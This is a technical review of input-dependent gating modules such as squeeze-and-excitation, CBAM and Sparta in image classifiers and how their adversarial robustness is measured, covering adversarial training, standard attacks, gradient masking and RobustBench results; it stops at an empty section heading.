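# Input-dependent feature amplification and the robustness of neural network classifiers

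## What input-dependent amplification is and how robustness is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Each layer of the network computes a set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Many classifiers also use input-dependent feature amplification, in which small components compute multipliers from the current input and apply them to the network's internal numbers, so that some grow and others shrink.

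Engineers first added such components to raise accuracy on ordinary test images. Researchers later proposed them as protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed very slightly, often invisibly to a person, to make the classifier fail. If the change affects the output mainly through certain internal numbers, a component that reduces those numbers should weaken the attack. Researchers also hope these components will help with unintended changes such as noise and fog. It is hard to tell whether they work, because a component that reacts to the input also reacts to the attacker's change, and because many published measurements of robustness turned out to be too high when the classifiers faced stronger attacks.

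### Features, gates and fixed scales

A feature, or activation, is a single number that a network computes inside itself from the input and passes on to later layers. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, each filter produces a whole map of features, one for every position, and such a map is a channel. A gate is a multiplier, computed from the current input, that acts on a feature, on a channel or on the output of a whole sub-network:

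z′ = g(x) · z

Here x is the input, z is the feature before gating, g(x) is the gate's value for that input, and z′ is what the next layer receives. A value above one amplifies the feature, a value between zero and one attenuates it, and zero removes it. The squeeze-and-excitation block, for example, computes one gate per channel. The function g is usually a small network, and training adjusts its weights together with the rest of the classifier's to reduce the same loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's answers are). No one specifies which features to amplify, so a gate trained only on clean images learns to scale features in ways that help on clean images, and there is no particular reason to expect the same scaling to help under attack.

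Ordinary layers also contain learned multipliers, but these are not gates because they are fixed after training. For example, *Weight Map Layer for Noise and Adversarial Attack Robustness* (Amer and Maul, 2019) multiplies every position of a feature map by its own learned weight. These weights are the same for every image, so an attacker cannot change them by changing the image. A fixed scale also adds little to what a network can express, since the next linear layer could absorb the same factor into its own weights. A linear layer cannot reproduce a gate, which multiplies one function of the input by another.

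Gating is less exotic than it may sound. The most familiar activation function in deep learning, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative features by zero and leaves positive ones alone. One can write it as

ReLU(z) = 1[z > 0] · z

where 1[z > 0] equals one if z is positive and zero otherwise. That is a gate with two settings, which the feature itself controls. Every ReLU network already switches parts of itself on and off for each input.

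Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, used this view to study how gates change when a network learns to resist attacks. They worked with deep linearly gated networks, which split a classifier into two halves. The first half is linear and only determines which gates are open. The second half takes a constant input of ones and computes the answer through the open gates. The image affects the answer only through the gates, so an attacker can change the answer only by changing gates. Because the first half is linear, each gate also has a flat boundary in the space of images, with the gate open on one side and closed on the other, and one can measure an image's distance from that boundary.

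The researchers trained such networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), once in the standard way and once on attacked images. After training on attacked images, any given gate flipped on fewer test images under attack, and the boundaries tended to lie farther from the data. When the researchers masked the gates with the most distant boundaries, the robustly trained networks lost much of their accuracy on both clean and attacked images. For the fully connected MNIST network, training on attacked images raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 1.6% to 49.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 97.7% to 66.4%. These are small networks on easy data, and Rao and colleagues used only one kind of attack (PGD, described below). Still, the finding illustrates a robust gate as one that small changes to the image do not flip.

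### Amplifying in the absolute and in the relative sense

Many gates end in a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), whose value lies strictly between zero and one. Such a gate can only attenuate a feature, but it amplifies the feature relative to others if it attenuates it less than their gates attenuate them. For example, if two features both equal 1.0 and their gates equal 0.9 and 0.3, the gated features are 0.9 and 0.3, so the first is now three times the second. A normalisation layer or the next layer's weights can restore the overall size without changing this ratio. For most of the modules in this literature, this relative sense of amplification is the one that matters.

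Suppose the class scores are a linear function of the last features, s = Wz, with no constant term. If a gate multiplies every feature by the same positive number c, the scores become cWz, and the class with the highest score stays the same. However, the network becomes more confident as c grows, because the probabilities it derives from the scores become more extreme. When c is large, the loss on a correctly classified image is so close to zero that its gradient nearly vanishes in the computer's arithmetic, and an attack that relies on this gradient stalls. A module that only scaled all features up equally would therefore leave the classifier exactly as vulnerable as before, but it could still score well against a naive attack.

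### Why a gate can make matters worse

An attacker cares about sensitivity, meaning how much the output moves when the input moves a little. For a single input value x, the product rule of calculus gives the sensitivity of a gated feature:

dz′/dx = g(x) · dz/dx + z · dg/dx

When most people think about gating, they think of the term g(x) · dz/dx, which is the feature's sensitivity multiplied by the gate. A gate below one reduces that sensitivity. The term z · dg/dx is easier to overlook. The gate also depends on the input, so a change in the input changes the gate, which rescales the whole feature. This second term can dominate if the feature is large and the gate changes steeply with the input.

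Take the feature z = x, with the gate σ(20(x − 0.5)), so that

z′ = x · σ(20(x − 0.5))

At x = 0.5 the sigmoid equals one half, and the gate cuts the signal from 0.5 to 0.25. The slope of a sigmoid at its midpoint is one quarter, and the factor 20 inside makes it 20 × 0.25 = 5. The sensitivity is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3

The sensitivity would be 1 without a gate and 0.5 with the gate held fixed at one half. Although the gate halves the signal, it triples the sensitivity compared with having no gate. If the attacker may raise x by 8/255 (about 0.031), a common limit in this field, the ungated feature rises by 0.031, or about 6% of its size. The gated feature rises by about 0.096, or nearly 39% of its smaller size.

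The gate substantially increases sensitivity only where it is steep. At x = 0.9, the same gate is almost fully open and almost flat, so it has little effect on the sensitivity, which is about 1.01. An attacker benefits when inputs are near the steep part of a gate, which is consistent with Rao and colleagues' observation that robust training increases the distance between the data and the gates' boundaries.

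The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the gate is σ(−4(x − 0.5)), which falls gently as the feature rises. At x = 0.5 its value is 0.5 and its slope is −1, so the sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the gate protects the feature around that point. Whether gating helps or hurts depends on how steep the gates are, which way they move and where the data lie, all of which are determined by training.

Replacing the sigmoid with a hard threshold creates a different problem. If the gate is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, the output stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps to 0.5. The gate's slope is exactly zero on either side of the threshold, so the gradient that software computes does not reflect the jump. At x = 0.49 the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow, although a change of 0.011 would push the output above 0.5. (ReLU avoids this because its switch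 sits at z = 0, where the feature it multiplies is also zero.) A hard gate is therefore more fragile than a sigmoid gate but also harder to attack with standard tools, and a careless evaluator will mistake that difficulty for robustness.

### Robust and non-robust features

The case for gates as a defence assumes that some features deserve amplification more than others. The usual way to make this precise goes back to work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, which Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, restate. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

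E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. A non-robust feature is useful for classifying clean images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues argued that standard training learns many such features because they predict well, and that adversarial examples work by exploiting them.

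On this account, a gate should turn the non-robust features down. Springer and colleagues give a reason to expect that this will have a drawback. They asked whether non-robust features respond to meaningless quirks of a dataset or to small pieces, such as a cat's whiskers, of the same patterns that robust features respond to. To find out, they gave each training image a random new label, perturbed the image until a network assigned it that label, and trained a new classifier on the resulting data, in which only non-robust features predict the label. They then built test images in which only robust features carry information, by adjusting an unrelated image until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it had to the original.

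If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier should have scored about 10% on these test images, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. It scored between 21% and 23%. Some leakage of robust features into the training data might explain part of that, so the researchers also trained a version in which robust features pointed systematically to the wrong class. It still scored between 11% and 14%, slightly above chance, which counts against the quirk theory. The two kinds of feature therefore seem to be at least partly entangled, so a module that attenuates a non-robust feature also discards some information about what the picture shows.

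### Adversarial training

The defence against which all others have to compete changes the training and can leave the architecture alone. Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss ℓ on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

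The symbol ‖δ‖∞ denotes the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. For each batch of images, an attack performs the inner maximisation in the formula by searching for the perturbations that most increase the current network's loss. Training then updates the network's weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. Attacks can only approximate the maximum, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of the attack.

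On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark, a standard network correctly classifies 94.78% of clean test images and 0.0% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 correctly classifies 87.14% of clean images and 44.04% of attacked ones. This loss of clean accuracy is typical. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 (small images in a hundred classes), and 8.5 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes).

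In gated models, the gate's contribution to robustness is hard to isolate because most serious proposals train the gate adversarially along with the rest of the network. The measured robustness is then mostly the effect of adversarial training, and the gate itself may add a few points or make the model less robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the added component weakening the attack used during training, so that the network never learned to withstand the worst perturbations.

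### The standard attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which the loss rises, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

FGSM is cheap and weak. It would find the worst perturbation only if the loss were a straight slope across the whole budget.

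Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. From a random starting point within the budget it repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj clips the result back into the permitted range. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. The same procedure usually supplies the inner maximisation in adversarial training.

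The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attacks instead look for the smallest successful perturbation. They maximise L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖ and search over λ, which weighs success against size. Many papers on defences use "C&W" more loosely to mean PGD run with the loss function that Carlini and Wagner recommend, which compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the other classes.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks with fixed settings, which makes results from different papers comparable. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when all class scores are multiplied by a common factor, which counters the scaling trick described above. The third attack searches for the nearest point at which the classifier's prediction changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients;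 it tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. In a *RobustBench* tutorial by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a well-known robust model tested on only 50 images classified 58% correctly under plain PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four components.

All of these procedures search for adversarial examples, and a failed search doesn't prove that a better one would also fail. Robust accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show there is no way around a defence, because an attacker needs only one.

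### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients do not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They circumvented six of these completely and one partially. The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

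"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three sources of obfuscated gradients, and gates can produce similar effects. A defence "shatters" gradients when it contains steps with no useful derivative, such as a hard threshold. It makes gradients random when it draws random numbers at test time, as would a gate that samples which channels to keep. Gradients can also vanish or explode in very deep computations, and the gradient through a sigmoid gate nearly vanishes when the gate's output is close to 0 or 1.

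The first two cases have standard remedies. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the forward pass unchanged and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation only when computing gradients. With a hard gate, the attacker would compute the output with the real switch and the gradient with the slope of a sigmoid. Athalye and colleagues stress that the replacement should stay out of the forward pass, because using it in both directions often gave a far weaker attack. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, so that the attack targets the network's typical behaviour rather than its behaviour on a single draw.

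The same paper lists five symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is strictly stronger, so it must be getting stuck.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals do better than attacks with full access.
- With an unlimited budget the attack still fails on some images. Anyone who may replace the whole picture can fool any classifier.
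- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not bring the attack more success.

These checks take little compute, but authors still skip them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes SABRE, a defence whose reported accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, which is the first symptom on the list. SABRE's evaluation also included no adaptive attack.

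An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020 most researchers proposing new defences reported adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues checked whether these evaluations were reliable. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks tended to be simpler than the ones they replaced. They typically used a loss function that increases as the attack gets closer to success, and applied it to the whole defence or to the one or two components that matter. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack.

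### An example: "ensemble everything everywhere"

The tests have been applied to a more recent defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It feeds the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise added, then reads class scores from several layers and combines them by a rule called CrossMax. The rule rescales the scores and, for each class, takes the third-highest value among the layers. The layer that supplies this value changes from image to image, so CrossMax is similar to the hard gates above.

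The defence looked credible because it did well under AutoAttack and because, when an image was optimised so that the network would classify it as a cat, people could also see cat-like features in it. Researchers had come to regard such features as a sign of a robust model.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) started with two diagnostic tests. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, much of which smoothed out once they held the random numbers constant. They also ran a unit test for attacks, which retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack from the original evaluation passed 60% of the time when it should always have passed, so the high robust accuracy was little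 evidence that the defence was robust.

Then they built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of their copy of the model from 88.9% on clean images to 61.8%, and PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. The largest single gain came from removing CrossMax when computing the perturbations. They attacked a version of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead, then applied those perturbations to the real defence, and accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%. More steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%, and taking the better of two such attacks for each image lowered it to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding fall was from 47.9% to 13.6%. These figures come from 100 test images, so the last digits mean little, but the fall from 62% to 11% is too large for that to matter.

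The attackers also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, several attack stages ran in sequence, and each measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted limit. Fort found the bug, and correcting it raised the defence's accuracy from near zero to the figures above. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and having a separate program check them against the budget. Readers of any attack paper can reasonably ask whether this check was done.

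### Changes that no attacker chose

A second kind of robustness is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between training and test images that nobody designed to cause errors. Researchers measure it by running the classifier on a different test set and counting its errors, without searching for inputs that cause them. For ImageNet, they use three broad types of test set.

Corrupted sets contain the original test images, degraded by computer. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts at five levels of severity, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The RobustBench team added ImageNet-3DCC to its benchmark in 2022 because models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC uses the geometry of the scene to produce more realistic effects, such as fog that thickens with distance.

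Re-styled sets keep the object and change its appearance. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions; ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings; and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted with the texture of artworks. Re-collected sets consist of new photographs. ImageNet-V2 follows the original collection procedure as closely as possible, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because an existing classifier got them wrong.

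Robustness to an attacker does not automatically carry over to other changes in the input, such as fog. Croce and colleagues report that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest fog, a standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. They also note that fog is an unfavourable case and that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. A claim that a module "improves robustness" is still incomplete unless it specifies the attack or the shift, because a module may improve robustness to one and reduce it to the other.

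### The records in 2026

RobustBench is the closest thing the field has to a standard leaderboard. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and, because some defences may have adapted to AutoAttack, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive evaluations. It ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for them under attack, listed in a column headed "best known". To be eligible, a model must in general have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop at test time, since defences that violate these conditions often only make gradient attacks harder. These rules allow a deterministic gate with a smooth slope but exclude one that samples at random.

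As of April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its makers relied on the scale of this very large convolutional network and on 300 million additional synthetic training images, without adding a special defensive module. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also lists it first. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 first, with a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

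Other sources name a different leader, *MeanSparse* (2024). The paper describes an operator, inserted into a finished network, that flattens small variations of each feature around its mean. It reports record accuracies under AutoAttack of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack, therefore puts it first in July 2026. But when evaluators used PGD-type attacks with BPDA to get past the operator, accuracy fell to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and 42.25% on CIFAR-100, both slightly below the network without the operator. The ImageNet figure deserves some caution for the same reason.

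Bunzel also observes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The field may have progressed since then, because authors have to submit their models to the leaderboard, but new modules have had the same well-known target for two years. A gated network with a reported 55% on CIFAR-10 is not near the best results, though it may be of interest for what it shows about gates.

### Two controls for a gated model

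Suppose a paper reports that a network with a gating module keeps 50% accuracy under attack, while the baseline keeps 46%. The difference could come from the module rescaling features. The module might instead have helped the other weights reach better values during training and have no effect afterward. It also adds parameters, and larger networks tend to be more robust after adversarial training. Finally, the attack may have been adequate for the baseline but too weak for the gated network. An adaptive attack addresses this last possibility, and two comparisons address the others.

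One test is to switch off the gate in the trained model by setting g(x) to one or to its average over the training data. If accuracy under attack falls from 50% to 46%, the input-dependent rescaling matters. If accuracy stays at 50%, the rescaling was not responsible for the robustness, whatever the module contributed during training. However, the later layers were trained on gated features and may fail simply because their inputs are now too large. Using the average gate value reduces this problem, but if clean accuracy also collapses, the result reveals little about robustness. The MeanSparse entries on RobustBench already provide this comparison, because the operator was added to a network after training. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy by 1.57 points under AutoAttack but lowered it by 0.61 points under the strongest known attack.

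The other comparison is with an ungated model of equal size, trained in the same way on the same data. Amer and Maul provide an early example, though for fixed scales. Their weight map network for MNIST had 1.16 million parameters, while the ordinary network with a similar amount of computation had 261,000, so they also trained a "wide" ordinary network with 1.19 million. The wide network made slightly more errors on clean images than the smaller ordinary one (1.00% against 0.85%), which suggests that parameters alone were not an advantage there. It also needed about eighty times as much computation as the weight map network. As this example shows, it is often impractical to match both the number of parameters and the amount of computation, so a paper that matches only one should at least report the other.

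Both comparisons require a new attack on each version of the model. Perturbations computed against the gated network exploit that network's weaknesses, so an ungated network may resist them only because they were computed for a different model.

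## Attention blocks in convolutional networks: squeeze-and-excitation and its relatives

The squeeze-and-excitation block is a small gate network that computes one multiplier per channel. It raises clean accuracy with little extra computation, and it became a standard part of convolutional networks such as MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet. Two large studies that used adversarial training reached different conclusions about whether it helps under attack. Engineers call it an attention block because it emphasises some features over others, but it works differently from the token attention in vision transformers.

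### How the block works

Suppose a layer produces C channels, each a map of H × W features, and let u_c(i, j) be the feature of channel c at position (i, j). The "squeeze" step averages each channel over all positions:

z_c = (1 / (H · W)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ u_c(i, j)

The "excitation" step passes the C averages through a network with two layers:

s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z))

The matrix W₁ reduces the C averages to C/r numbers, and W₂ expands these back to C. The reduction ratio r therefore sets how narrow the bottleneck is. With 256 channels and r = 16, for example, the middle layer has 16 units. The sigmoid σ turns each result into a gate, and the block multiplies the whole channel by it:

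ũ_c(i, j) = s_c · u_c(i, j)

Each gate depends on the averages of all the channels, and each average depends on the whole image, so a change in one corner can rescale a channel at every position.

The two matrices have 2C²/r weights per block. For a network whose stage s contains N_s blocks with C_s channels each, the total is

(2 / r) · Σₛ N_s · C_s²

ResNet-50 is a common 50-layer residual network, in which each block adds its input to its output through a "skip connection". Its four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels respectively. At r = 16, the gates add about 2.5 million weights to the original 25 million, and more than 60% of the added weights are in the last stage. Computation rises by only 0.26%.

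### What the gates do on clean images

Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the block in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) and won that year's ImageNet competition with it. Their ensemble of networks left the true class out of its five best guesses for 2.251% of images (the top-5 error), compared with 2.991% for the previous year's winner. Adding the block to a single ResNet-50 reduced the ordinary (top-1) error from 24.80% to 23.29%, close to the 23.17% of a ResNet-101, which needs about twice as much computation.

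"Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks" also tests the parts of the block separately, with longer training. The error was 23.30% without the block and 22.28% with it. A version with the same number of weights but no averaging, which computed its gates separately at each position, reached only 22.93%. Most of the gain therefore depended on information from the whole image, not on the added parameters. Replacing the sigmoid with a ReLU, which has no upper limit, raised the error to 23.47%, slightly worse than having no block.

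The reduction ratio r made almost no difference between r = 2 and r = 16, with errors from 22.25% to 22.29%, but the error rose to 22.72% at r = 32.

Hu and colleagues also examined the gate values. In early layers, the gates were similar for goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs, and in later layers they differed more by class. In one of the last squeeze-and-excitation blocks, most gates were close to one, so the block left its input almost unchanged. Removing these blocks from the final stage raised top-5 error by less than 0.1 points, which shows that the network made little use of some of its gates.

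### Gates that also depend on position

A squeeze-and-excitation block cannot attenuate a channel in the background while preserving it on the object. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, added a second gate for this purpose. Their module first computes channel gates, using each channel's maximum as well as its average:

M_c = σ(MLP(average over positions) + MLP(maximum over positions))

MLP stands for the same two-layer bottleneck as before, shared between the two inputs. The module then takes the average and the maximum over the channels at each position, which gives two maps, and runs a 7 × 7 filter over them:

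M_s = σ(filter([average over channels; maximum over channels]))

The spatial gate multiplies every channel at a given position by the same value. In Woo and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a plain ResNet-50 had an error of 24.56%. Squeeze-and-excitation reduced it to 23.14%, Woo and colleagues' channel gates reduced it to 22.80%, and adding spatial gates to the channel gates reduced it to 22.66%. The spatial gates therefore contributed relatively little to clean accuracy.

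Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SPARTA*, went further and gave every feature its own gate. Sparta replaces the ReLU activation with

y_p = ReLU(x_p) · φ(x)[p]

where p is one position in one channel and φ is a small network that combines a spatial map with a vector of channel weights and ends in a sigmoid. Unlike the other two modules, Sparta was meant as a defence. Its designers reasoned that the gates would suppress corrupted features and would also shrink the gradients that an attacker needs, making the attack "harder to be optimized". The second part of this argument is worrying, because it comes close to describing gradient masking.

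The experiments do not dispel that worry. Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, using attacks that push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Under 50 steps of the same attack, accuracy was 24.36% with ReLU and 27.45% with Sparta. The Sparta network's accuracy had been 70.69% under 10 steps, so 10 steps were far too few, and more than 50 might have lowered both networks' accuracy further. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 2.26% with ReLU and 2.62% with Sparta, so both networks were almost completely broken and Sparta's advantage had shrunk from about three percentage points to about a third of a point.

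Sparta also gave almost no robustness without adversarial training, with 0.15% accuracy under a 10-step attack, compared with zero for ReLU. In one experiment, the researchers froze the weights of a Sparta module trained in a ResNet-18 and trained a ResNet-34 around it. Accuracy under the 50-step attack was 26.79%, compared with 24.85% for ReLU and 27.09% for a module trained together with the network. In the other direction, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, the frozen module improved accuracy over ReLU by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a module trained together with the network. The gates themselves can therefore help a network they were not trained with, at least against this attack, but how much they help varies a lot.

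### Opposite results under adversarial training

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to find out which parts of an architecture matter. They tested squeeze-and-excitation on CIFAR-10 in a residual network with 265 million parameters, with a budget of 8/255. They trained it with TRADES, an adversarial training method whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. Adding the plain block at r = 16 lowered clean accuracy from 85.47% to 84.56% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.49% to 56.87%. The drop in accuracy under attack is about three times the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.21 points), so it is probably real, though small.

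The researchers suspected that the block suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. They added a skip connection around it, which they call residual SE:

ũ_c = u_c + s_c · u_c = (1 + s_c) · u_c

The residual version's multiplier lies between one and two, so it can at most double one channel's strength relative to another, while a plain block can increase it many times over. If the sigmoids for two channels receive 2 and −1, for example, the plain gates are 0.88 and 0.27, a ratio of 3.3. The residual multipliers are 1.88 and 1.27, a ratio of 1.5.

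The skip connection also limits how much an attacker gains by changing the gates. Let t be the input to the sigmoid and s its output. Without the skip connection, the relative change in the gate is (1 − s) times a small change in t, and this factor is close to 1 when the gate is nearly closed. With the skip connection, the factor becomes s(1 − s)/(1 + s), which is at most about 0.17.

Residual SE raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.3 to 0.5 points, to between 57.77% and 57.98% depending on r. These gains are close to the noise, but the block added one point (from 59.48% to 60.48%) in a network that also had Huang and colleagues' other improvements. The researchers did not report AutoAttack results for these comparisons. They also did not measure the gates to check whether excessive suppression was the problem, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

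In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite on ImageNet. They inserted the plain block into a ResNet-50 with r = 4 and used a fast form of adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 56.05% to 57.83%. Accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 30.59% to 32.64% at a budget of 4/255, and it also rose at 2/255 and 8/255.

Their tables also compare RegNetX-8GF and RegNetY-8GF, two networks from one family with nearly equal size (40 and 39 million parameters). The Y version adds squeeze-and-excitation blocks. With the same training and attack, the X version kept 36.89% accuracy and the Y version 40.15%. The two also differ somewhat in depth and width, so the blocks may not explain the whole difference, but the Y version's higher accuracy is not due to having more parameters.

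### Does the reduction ratio explain the disagreement?

Peng and colleagues proposed that the results differed because Huang and colleagues had tested the plain block only at r = 16. To check, they trained a WideResNet-22-10 (about 27 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 at six values of r. The table shows their results next to those of the earlier study. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, roughly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

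| Study (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Block | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | none | 85.47% | 57.49% | 67.3% |
| | plain, r = 16 | 84.56% | 56.87% | 67.3% |
| | residual, r = 16 | 85.75% | 57.86% | 67.5% |
| | residual, r = 64 | 85.61% | 57.77% | 67.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | none | 83.82% | 52.64% | 62.8% |
| | plain, r = 2 | 86.95% | 53.48% | 61.5% |
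| | plain, r = 4 | 86.75% | 53.52% | 61.7% |
| | plain, r = 8 | 86.48% | 53.39% | 61.7% |
| | plain, r = 16 | 84.97% | 53.04% | 62.4% |
| | plain, r = 32 | 83.61% | 52.24% | 62.5% |
| | plain, r = 64 | 82.90% | 51.43% | 62.0% |

Robust accuracy does fall as r grows, and from r = 32 it is lower with the block than without it. Accuracy under AutoAttack follows the same pattern, at 48.38% without the block, 49.13% at r = 4 and 47.44% at r = 64. But at r = 16, the setting that supposedly caused the earlier loss, the block still improved accuracy by 0.40 points under PGD-20 and 0.51 under AutoAttack. Since the block helped at this ratio in one study and hurt in the other, the ratio alone cannot explain the disagreement.

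The width of the bottleneck doesn't explain it either. The plain block added 31 million parameters to the large network, which by the parameter-count formula implies middle layers of roughly 64 to 256 units, assuming that the number of channels doubles from stage to stage. In the smaller WideResNet, the block worked well with middle layers of that size, which correspond to a reduction ratio of about 2 or 3.

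The block's placement may explain part of the difference. Peng and colleagues put it directly after a 3 × 3 convolution. When Huang and colleagues tried that position, the block still reduced accuracy under PGD-20, but by 0.39 points instead of 0.62.

The difference in training method is a more likely explanation. The baseline in the CIFAR-10 sweep matches the network that Peng and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training, whereas the earlier study used TRADES. Their complete design, which includes the block and several other changes, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 3.51 points under standard adversarial training but by only 0.31 under TRADES. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, however, the gains were 0.97 and 1.32 points, respectively. Training the same network with both methods, with and without the block, would settle the question with a modest amount of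 compute.

The last column of the table suggests another reading of the dispute, in which the plain block changes a CIFAR-10 classifier's general accuracy but does little to protect it from attacks. On CIFAR-10, the block hardly changed the share of correct answers that survived an attack, and at low ratios it slightly reduced that share. Robust accuracy rose or fell mostly because the network classified more or fewer clean images correctly. On ImageNet, the surviving share rose from 54.6% to 56.4%, so the block may offer some protection there.

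Extra parameters probably don't explain the CIFAR-10 gains. Under standard adversarial training, replacing a WideResNet-22-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 added about 10 million parameters but raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.07 points. The block at r = 2 added about 1.6 million parameters and raised accuracy by 0.76 points. Neither study reports disabling the gates in a trained network.

A newer result makes the ImageNet evidence less certain. *EasyRobust* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for training robust vision models, reports that adding squeeze-and-excitation to a ResNet-50 lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.34%, with a similar effect in a ResNet-101. Peng and colleagues tested the block on its own in a ResNet-50 only with 10-step PGD, a weaker attack, which may partly explain their gain. Differences in training could also explain the different results. *EasyRobust* also reports that EfficientNets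 did better, although they contain the same kind of block.

### The robust residual design

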